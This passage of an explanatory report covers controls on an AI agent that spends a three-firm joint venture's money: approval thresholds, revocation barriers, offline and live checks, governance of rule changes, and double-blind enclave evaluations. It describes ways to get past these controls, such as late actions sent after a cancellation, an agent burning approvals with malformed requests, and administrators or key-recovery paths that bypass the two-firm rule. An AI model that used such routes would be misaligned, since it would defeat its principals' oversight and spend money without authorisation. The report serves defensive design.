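Suppose the gate sends a bank a request to pay a supplier €80,000, and the connection fails before the bank replies. The bank may have made the payment or rejected the request, or the request may still be on its way. If the gate releases the reservation and the agent tries again with new approvals, the supplier could receive €160,000.

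AID-Guard keeps the reservation while it queries the service about whether the action took effect. It frees the quota only if the service confirms that the action did not take effect and that it will reject any late copy of the request. Tong and colleagues call this second guarantee a *delivery fence*. The system may then either release the reservation or transfer it to one replacement request, but not both. If a service can't provide such a guarantee, the reservation stays in place until someone resolves the case by other means.

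The group tested this on the test system of Stripe, a payment company. All 210 trials of the basic rules, including repeated and conflicting requests, ended as expected. In 30 further trials, Stripe cancelled a payment, rejected a late attempt to confirm it, and completed one replacement. In another 30, the testers sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment. No payment went through twice, but the cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials did not test what happens when the confirmation does. Ten trials with a crash after cancellation also produced no duplicate payments.

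A gate can also crash before it sends the request. Wang stopped ZeroGate after it had consumed an approval but before it sent the request. On restart, the gate correctly rejected the used approval, and the tester had to resend the saved original request. This worked because the storage service could recognise a repeated write and the tester resent the request before the approval's five minutes ran out. The venture's gate should also save the exact request before sending it, and include an identifier that lets the bank recognise a duplicate.

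### When one firm withdraws

North and West have approved a €40,000 payment to a supplier on West's list, and West withdraws before the gate sends it. If East has also approved, the approvals from North and East are still enough. Otherwise, the payment returns to pending. Either East or West could then supply the missing approval if West took back only its approval, but only East could if West refused the payment or revoked its delegation.

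East couldn't replace West as an approver for an €80,000 payment, so the gate has to check every condition of the alternative approval, including East's current limits, rather than just count the remaining signatures.

Automatically replacing West's approval with East's follows the two-of-three rule but may be unwise, because West may have discovered that the invoice is forged, and North may have approved only because it trusted West to check. The gate should hold the payment briefly and show North and East why West withdrew. If neither withdraws, the payment can proceed, because the firms chose a rule that gives none of them a veto.

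Zhu and Wang (2026) give a general method for such cases in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. They call each original source of authority a *root*. In the joint venture, a root could be one firm's current delegation together with its approval of the payment. The system stores every minimal set of roots that is sufficient to authorise the payment, here {North, West}, {North, East} and {East, West}. It records one of these as the *selected support*, the set that currently authorises the payment. The others are possible replacements, but they authorise nothing until the system selects them.

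A list of everyone who approved would be ambiguous on its own. If the system treated every name as essential, West's withdrawal would stop a payment that North and East still support. If it treated any remaining name as enough, North could end up authorising the payment alone. With a selected support, the system can identify which payments depend on West and what could replace it.

The method responds to West's withdrawal in five steps:

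1. A central record retires West's current authority. From then on, nobody can use it to create new permits or delegations.
2. The system finds all the work whose selected support includes West, including queued requests and scheduled payments.
3. Each service where that work could take effect installs a *barrier*, which rejects any later request that still relies on West's retired authority.
4. Work with another sufficient set can switch to it. The rest must end.
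5. The system collects evidence from every service and accounts for each message that was in transit between them.

The switch in step 4 must be atomic. Suppose one process handles West's withdrawal and sees that East has approved. Before it records the change, East withdraws too. If the process then selects {North, East}, the payment relies on an approval that has been withdrawn. Zhu and Wang's method checks that every root in the new set is current and makes the switch in the same operation. It also requires the remaining action to stay the same, so the agent can't use the switch to change the amount.

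At the end, the system reports whether West's old authority can still cause anything. It reports *quiescent* if it can't, *not quiescent* if some work is still live, and *indeterminate* if evidence is missing. If a service doesn't reply, the result stays indeterminate, however long the system waits.

### Why cancelling is not enough

Zhu and Wang built a prototype and tested it on 17 cases. In the central experiment, a worker process had already scheduled an action when it received an order to cancel. The worker acknowledged the order and then submitted the action anyway. The outcome depended on what else the system had done:

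| Response to the withdrawal | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | accepted in both |
| Cancellation and retired authority, but no barrier | 1 | accepted |
| Cancellation, retired authority and a barrier | 2 | rejected in both |

The barrier also held in one case after a restart, and in another where a process had loaded its records before the withdrawal. Other cases tested a switch from one root to another, an attempt to use only part of a required set, and missing evidence. All 17 cases ended as the authors had specified, and a separately written checker confirmed every result. The authors then altered the test records in 44 ways, such as moving a message to the wrong side of the withdrawal, and recomputed all the hashes so that the records looked intact. The checker rejected all 44.

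These tests support the logic of the method, but no real bank or other outside service took part. The effects were entries in a local file, and the same authors wrote the prototype, the cases and the checker. None of the cases used a k-of-n rule. The model can represent a two-of-three rule as three sets of two, but the tests covered only simpler combinations, such as either of two roots or both together. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of services, because a barrier can't stop a payment that goes through a route nobody registered.

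For the joint venture, the result means that West can't reliably withdraw its approval by telling the agent to stop. The withdrawal has to reach whatever component makes the final decision to pay. If the bank can't install a barrier, the gate should keep approved payments in its own queue and send each one only when the bank can process it immediately.

### Keeping authority that others still support

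Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, study a related problem in networks of agents that delegate to one another. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent have each delegated work to a shared assistant, and the scheduling agent withdraws. VERA lets the assistant continue because the billing agent's delegation still authorises it. If G is the graph of delegations and e is the withdrawn one, the agents that lose their authority are

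lost(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where reach(G) contains every agent connected to an original source of authority, and "\\" removes the members of the second set from the first.

Simpler rules can remove too many agents or too few. Removing everything below the withdrawn delegation would disable the shared assistant. Removing only agents within the withdrawing company's own system would miss an agent at another company that got all its authority through that delegation. Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for agents. VERA's rule preserved shared agents in 320 cases where removing everything below the delegation would have cut them off. Liu and colleagues define VERA's answer as the correct one, so this result measures how often the choice of rule matters in those workflows and provides little evidence about real withdrawals.

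VERA treats delegations as alternatives, and its authors state that it doesn't cover threshold approval. If the joint venture used it for payments, the agent would keep its authority after both East and West withdrew, because one path through North would remain. The same idea works for the venture if the threshold rule replaces the search for a path. Let S(p) be the firms that support payment p, and R the firms that withdraw. The payments that lose their authority are

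lost(R) = { p : f(S(p)) = yes and f(S(p) without R) = no }

Under either rule, the gate must apply all recorded withdrawals together. If all three firms have approved a payment and West and East then withdraw at the same time, only North still supports it. Either withdrawal alone would leave enough support, so a gate that tested each one separately against the original three approvals would let the payment through. Liu and colleagues prove the equivalent result for delegation paths.

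VERA determines which agents should lose authority but does not specify how quickly the revocation reaches them or what happens to requests they have already sent. Zhu and Wang's barriers complement VERA by addressing the requests already sent.

### Before, during and after the payment

The effect of a withdrawal depends on how far the payment has progressed:

| When West withdraws | What happens to the payment | What happens to the money |
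|---|---|---|
| Before the gate consumes the approvals | It switches to North and East, or returns to pending | The gate has reserved nothing |
| After that, but before the bank accepts the payment | It switches to North and East, or a barrier stops it | It stays reserved until the bank confirms the outcome |
| After the bank accepts the payment | It stands | The gate records it as spent |

The middle row is the difficult one in practice, because West and the gate may act within the same second. The system needs one recorded point that settles which came first. For services outside its own database, AID-Guard uses the moment it stores the request for sending. A revocation recorded before then blocks the request, while a later one prevents further use of the authority but doesn't recall what the system has already submitted. Zhu and Wang put the point at the service. A payment that reaches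 the bank after West's withdrawal but before the barrier may still go through, and the bank must issue a receipt for it. Their approach can stop a payment at a later stage than AID-Guard can, but it needs more cooperation from the bank.

After the bank has accepted the payment, West can request a recall, but that is a new proposed action that needs its own approvals. The venture may want to let any one firm request a recall, since a mistaken recall usually does less harm than a mistaken payment. The gate should keep West's original approval on record, marked with the time of the withdrawal, so that an auditor can see that two firms supported the payment when it went out.

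A withdrawal can stop a staged purchase halfway. Suppose North and West approved the program for the pumps, and West withdraws after the venture has paid the €12,000 deposit. The remaining €28,000 then needs East's approval, and without it the venture may lose the deposit or break its contract with the manufacturer. The firms should decide before paying a deposit whether a withdrawal can still stop the final payment.

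## When the principals are separate organisations

If West withdraws an approval, the withdrawal takes effect only if whoever runs the gate acts on it. Inside one company, management can order an employee to correct the gate's records, but nobody has that power over North, East and West together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term *federated governance* for cases where several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Each organisation loses the control it would have over a system of its own.

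Somebody still has to do four jobs, and a dishonest person in any of them could get a payment through on one firm's approval:

| Job | How its holder could defeat the two-firm rule |
|---|---|
| Keep the roster of eligible approvers | Add an accomplice under another firm's name |
| Fix the policy version | Put a one-of-three policy in force for a minute |
| Vouch for each firm's representatives | Certify their own key as that of East's treasurer |
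| Enforce the result | Send the payment without checking anything |

Vouching is the easiest job to divide. Only East knows who its treasurer is, so East should certify the treasurer's key with a company key, and the gate should accept an approver for East only if East's company key has certified them. The roster then needs to list only the three company keys. Its keeper can't invent an approver for East without replacing East's company key, and the other firms can check for that replacement.

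The gate must also verify that the company key belongs to East. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, distinguishes obtaining an organisation's key from establishing that it belongs to the real organisation. Software can obtain the key automatically, but establishing whose it is always depends on an initial act of trust. The venture's three firms can exchange keys in person when they sign their agreement, and later use each old key to sign its replacement. An agent dealing with an unknown supplier has no such meeting behind it, so its principals must decide how much doubt they can accept for the sum at stake.

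### Who runs the gate

The firms can let one of them run the gate, hire a neutral operator, or each run a gate of their own:

| Arrangement | Whom East must trust | What one dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| North runs the gate | North | Pay alone, or block any payment |
| A neutral operator runs it | The operator | Pay alone, or block any payment |
| Each firm runs a gate, and the bank needs signatures from two | The bank, but no single firm | Break a shared budget, unless the bank enforces it |

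If North runs the gate and holds the bank credential, it can break the two-firm rule, and East and West have only its promise that it won't. They can still compare the bank statements with the signed approvals, and a payment with too few approvals would be evidence against North. This check may be enough for sums they could recover from North afterwards.

A neutral operator has less reason to cheat, but all three firms depend on its security. Safe was a neutral supplier to Bybit, and the thieves got in through a Safe developer's computer. The venture's bank is the best candidate if it is willing to verify the approvals, because the firms already trust it with the money.

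With separate gates, each firm checks the approvals and the policy for itself. Two dishonest firms could still release a payment through their gates, but they could do that anyway by approving it. Requiring only two of the three gates also improves availability. If each gate works 99% of the time, at least two work 99.97% of the time, while all three work only 97% of the time.

Shared budgets are the weak point of this arrangement. Suppose €150,000 remains and two €80,000 payments have enough approvals. North's gate reserves money for the first payment and refuses the second, while West's gate does the opposite. If East's gate improperly signs both, each payment has two gates' signatures and the venture overspends by €10,000. The bank sees every payment, so it should enforce the budget limit.

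Separate gates can also reach different decisions even when every firm acts in good faith. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a pre-draft by Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a digital identity standards body, warns that organisations may interpret the same delegation differently. One gate might apply East's €50,000 limit before tax and another after tax. The firms should agree on a set of test payments, including edge cases, and run them through all three gates before using real money.

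A requirement for approval can be lost when authority passes between organisations. Reece wants the delegation itself to include the requirement, so that later holders can tighten it but never remove it, and any system that doesn't recognise it must refuse the action. The draft includes implementation reports from two other projects, Schrock's EMILIA Protocol and OASNT. Both reportedly tie human approvals to exact actions, but neither carries the requirement along the delegation chain. Reece suspects that current formats can't express it. Reece also reports an implementation of the whole list of requirements, but gives no details. For now, every system that can spend the venture's money needs its own copy of the two-firm rule.

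### Checking offline or asking each time

Before it pays, the gate must check whether West's approval still stands. It can do this *offline*, using the signature, its stored copy of West's key and the latest list of withdrawals, or *live*, by querying West's server.

Reece names three drawbacks of live checks. They add delay, they fail when the other organisation's server is down, and they reveal to that organisation when and where its agent is using its authority. For the venture's payments, the delay is trivial next to the hours spent waiting for treasurers. Privacy is also a minor concern when the gate checks with West about a payment that West has approved. But if suppliers asked West's server to confirm the agent's mandate before quoting a price, West would learn about every negotiation, including any that North and East wanted to keep to themselves.

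The main drawback is that a firm's server may fail to respond. If each server responds 99% of the time, a payment that relies on two firms gets both responses about 98% of the time. The gate could allow the payment when a response is missing, as most systems do according to *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another draft from the foundation, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp. But then anyone who can interrupt the connection can hide the fact that a firm has withdrawn its authorisation. Bucci and Lu would have the gate refuse even during an outage. The threat model allows exceptions, such as emergency access, if the designers justify them in advance, but paying a supplier's invoice would rarely qualify.

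Offline checks keep working during an outage, but they can miss recent withdrawals. Suppose West publishes a signed list every 10 minutes and the gate accepts lists up to 30 minutes old. A withdrawal normally reaches the gate within 10 minutes. An attacker who blocks new lists can hide a withdrawal for up to 30 minutes, after which the gate stops relying on West's approvals. Reece calls for an age limit like this one, and for a stricter limit where an action could do more harm.

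The three firms could combine the advantages of both methods. Every minute, each firm could send the gate a signed message listing the approvals it has withdrawn or confirming that it has withdrawn none. If a firm sent nothing for five minutes, the gate would stop counting its approvals. Each message would cover all pending payments, so the gate would never reveal which one it was about to send. This would be practical for three firms that know each other, but not for thousands of strangers.

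Neither method determines what happens if West withdraws just as the payment is going out. Bucci and Lu ask organisations to decide in advance whether an action already under way may finish, and how to record it.

An offline check also can't show that an approval is unused. A single gate can check its own record of used approvals, but with three gates, the bank has to reject duplicates.

Reece adds that a gate should use up an approval only when it admits the action. Otherwise an agent could destroy two genuine approvals each time it submitted the payment with the amount wrong by one cent and was refused. The records would show only that the gate had correctly refused bad requests. The damage would be worst where people had approved actions in advance because they expected to be out of contact.

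### Who may change the rule

If the gate has a single administrator who can edit its policy and enrol keys, that person can change "two of three" to "one of three", approve a payment with a newly enrolled key, and change the policy back, all without any treasurer taking part. The threshold gives no protection against this administrator, or against anyone who steals the administrator's password.

Let f be the rule for payments and g the rule for changing f. Any group that satisfies g can rewrite f to suit itself, so a group S can make a payment if

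f(S) = yes or g(S) = yes

The payment rule f keeps its strength only if every group that satisfies g, the rule for changing f, also satisfies f. The venture passes this test because it needs two firms for a payment and all three for a change to the mandate. The test is only a minimum, since Bybit's wallet also passed it by requiring the same three signatures for a payment and for a rule change. The rule for changing g must also be at least as strict as g. Otherwise a smaller group could weaken g and then f.

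Replacing a lost key can change the approval rule without anyone editing the policy. If the operator's help desk can enrol new keys for every firm, it can impersonate any two of them and approve payments. Treasurers' keys are easy to replace safely because each firm certifies its own replacements, but a lost company key is much harder to replace safely.

Suppose West loses its company key. If North and East are allowed to enrol a replacement, they could enrol a key that they control. They would then hold all three votes on the mandate, so two firms could change it despite the three-of-three rule. They would gain no new power over payments, which two firms can already make. If only West's old key can authorise a replacement, the firms can never change the mandate again.

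West can avoid most of this problem by registering a second company key in advance and keeping it in a safe. If both keys are lost, the agreement could let North and East propose a replacement that takes effect after 14 days. The gate would notify West's directors at addresses registered earlier, and West could object during that time. A thief with West's old key could also object, so the agreement needs to name an arbitrator who can settle the matter outside the software.

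Membership raises the same difficulty. If two firms can expel West, they can then satisfy a rule that requires "all firms" by themselves. But if expulsion needs West's consent, an insolvent West can stay and block every change. The agreement can list events that end a firm's membership and specify the evidence, such as a court's insolvency order. Admitting a fourth firm should need all three signatures, because the new firm could then join any one of the existing firms in making payments without the other two.

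The firms should apply the test for g to everyone who could change what the gate does. That includes anyone who can install new gate software, restore the gate's database from an old backup that shows used approvals as unused, or tell the bank to accept different signatories.

### A computation that needed two approvals

AI developers and outside evaluators face a problem like the hospital and university's. Running a test requires both the model's *weights*, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, and the evaluator's test questions. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep the questions secret because a developer that has seen them could train the model on them.

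In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried out a solution with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. They used a *secure enclave*, a protected processor that encrypts the data in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The enclave also produces an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software it is running. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe what had to happen before the computation ran:

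1. The organisations approved the network connections between their servers and the enclave, and changed their firewalls to allow them.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using invented stand-ins for the model and the questions. The researcher submitted it with policies for the inputs, the outputs and the run itself.
3. The Institute and Anthropic independently reviewed the code, the policies and the execution settings. Each could also check the enclave's attestation.
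4. Both approved and signed all the code that would run, without seeing each other's data.
5. Both could review a shared log of everything done in the project before giving final approval.

Only then could the researcher start the run. The model and questions travelled to the enclave over encrypted connections, the result went to the researcher, and the enclave shut down. Both approvals were required (a two-of-two rule), and each covered exact code under stated conditions.

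The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so about 96% of the time went on preparing and agreeing the computation. The test was tiny, with GPT-2, an old public model, standing in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset standing in for the Institute's questions. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The participants also relied on Microsoft and NVIDIA to verify the attestation. Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run a verification service, but that participants have to trust whoever does.

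The pilot therefore tested the approval process more than the protection of secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot didn't reach its main goal of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had done this with outside evaluators. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on questions of its own.

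*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind these tests. The enclave runs code only after both parties approve it. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power, and each party verifies the attestation for itself. A party may hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

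In the pilot, AVERI had to trust Google more than this design intends. Gemini relied on Google's own functions, so AVERI could neither inspect all the code nor restrict it to the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI was trying to keep its questions secret from Google, but Google supplied the model, the cloud and the verification, so the parties' checks were only partly separate.

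The joint venture could use this idea by having North host the gate in an enclave that runs code approved by all three firms. North could then stop payments but not miscount approvals. The firms would still need to keep the record of used approvals somewhere else, because North might restart the enclave with an old copy of its data.

### When European law requires two people

Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, paragraph 5), an organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a shopping centre's agent receives a face match and proposes sending a guard, the gate would have to hold that proposal until two qualified people had each checked the match.

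The rule covers a narrow group of systems. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes remote identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Statewatch's *Annex I*, which reproduces the Act's list of high-risk systems, excludes those whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The rule therefore does not cover unlocking a phone with a face. According to examples from the European Commission, it also does not cover a stadium entrance where visitors have to step in front of a camera.

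The only exception to the two-person requirement is for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, and it applies only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Police use is therefore not automatically exempt.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, along with the other obligations for this class of high-risk system. Systems already in use on that date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. The Commission's consolidated text shows no change to Article 14.

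Article 14(5) requires confirmation by two people, whereas the venture requires approval from separate firms. Under a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may come from one organisation or several, and may include the person operating the system, so two colleagues can satisfy the Act. The requirement that they verify the match "separately" is harder to meet, because a second person who merely confirms a colleague's answer has not done so. A gate can enforce part of this by hiding the first answer until the second person has recorded theirs.

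### Whether an approval binds the firm

A valid signature shows that somebody used East's approved key, but not that East's treasurer had the legal power to commit East. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

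*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the common law of agency to analyse such problems. It quotes a definition in which agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software fits this definition only by analogy. Approval by a person who does fit it, such as a treasurer, therefore has a legal use besides catching errors, because it gives a supplier someone whose authority can be assessed under the ordinary rules.

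Those rules distinguish *actual authority*, which the firm has really granted, from *apparent authority*, which an outsider reasonably infers from the firm's own conduct. The results differ between countries and contracts, but the common-law starting points are roughly these:

| What happened | Is East bound? |
|---|---|
| The treasurer approved a purchase within the limit set by East's board | Yes |
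| The treasurer exceeded the limit, and the supplier had no reason to know of it | Possibly, if East's conduct suggested that the treasurer had the power |
| The treasurer exceeded a limit that the supplier knew about | Usually not |
| A thief used the treasurer's key | Usually not, unless a contract, a statute or East's own conduct puts the risk on East |

The gate applies a different test from a court. It would discard East's approval of an €80,000 order because the delegation stops at €50,000, but a supplier who saw only the treasurer's signature might still have a claim against East.

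The two-firm rule has a similar gap. Suppose the agent orders pumps with North's approval alone. If the venture has honoured 20 such orders before, the supplier may reasonably believe that one approval is enough, and a court may hold the venture to the order. The gate would then block payment of a debt the venture legally owes. To prevent this, the venture should state in its supply contracts that orders above a certain amount bind it only with two firms' approvals, and give suppliers a way to verify those approvals. The gate should control orders as well as payments, since the debt usually begins with the order.

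The venture is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its software. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case involved one company, whereas a supplier dealing with three coprincipals also needs to know whom to pursue. If the venture is a company, the supplier normally claims against it. If it is only a contract or partnership between the firms, one firm may have to pay the whole debt and then recover the others' shares from them.

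A supplier should therefore treat a successful technical check as one piece of evidence. Reece recommends that such a check report only that the delegation presented was valid, not that it governed the action. The agent might, for example, have acted through North's own bank login instead. For a large order, the supplier can ask for a board resolution or a company register entry for the person who certified the treasurers' keys. The evidence has to lead to a person or institution because, as Bucci and colleagues point out, nobody can sanction an agent for misconduct.

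Blycha and colleagues propose an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent registry would tie each AI agent to one or more identified legal persons, and software would evaluate the legal terms attached to the agent whenever it acts. A supplier could then find out who is responsible for the venture's agent before accepting an order. But a registry can contain mistakes, and a supplier can rely on a wrong entry only if the law protects that reliance, as some countries' laws do for company registers. AULA's legislative basis, formal specification and empirical testing are still open questions. Kolt also argues for new technical and legal infrastructure, because ordinary monitoring and enforcement may not work for agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

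Until legislators act, the firms have to settle most of this by contract. Their agreement should specify which keys count as each firm's signature and who bears the loss if someone steals one. A sensible rule would make East responsible for payments approved with its stolen key until it reports the theft, and the gate's operator responsible after that. This would give East a reason to report quickly and the operator a reason to block the key at once.
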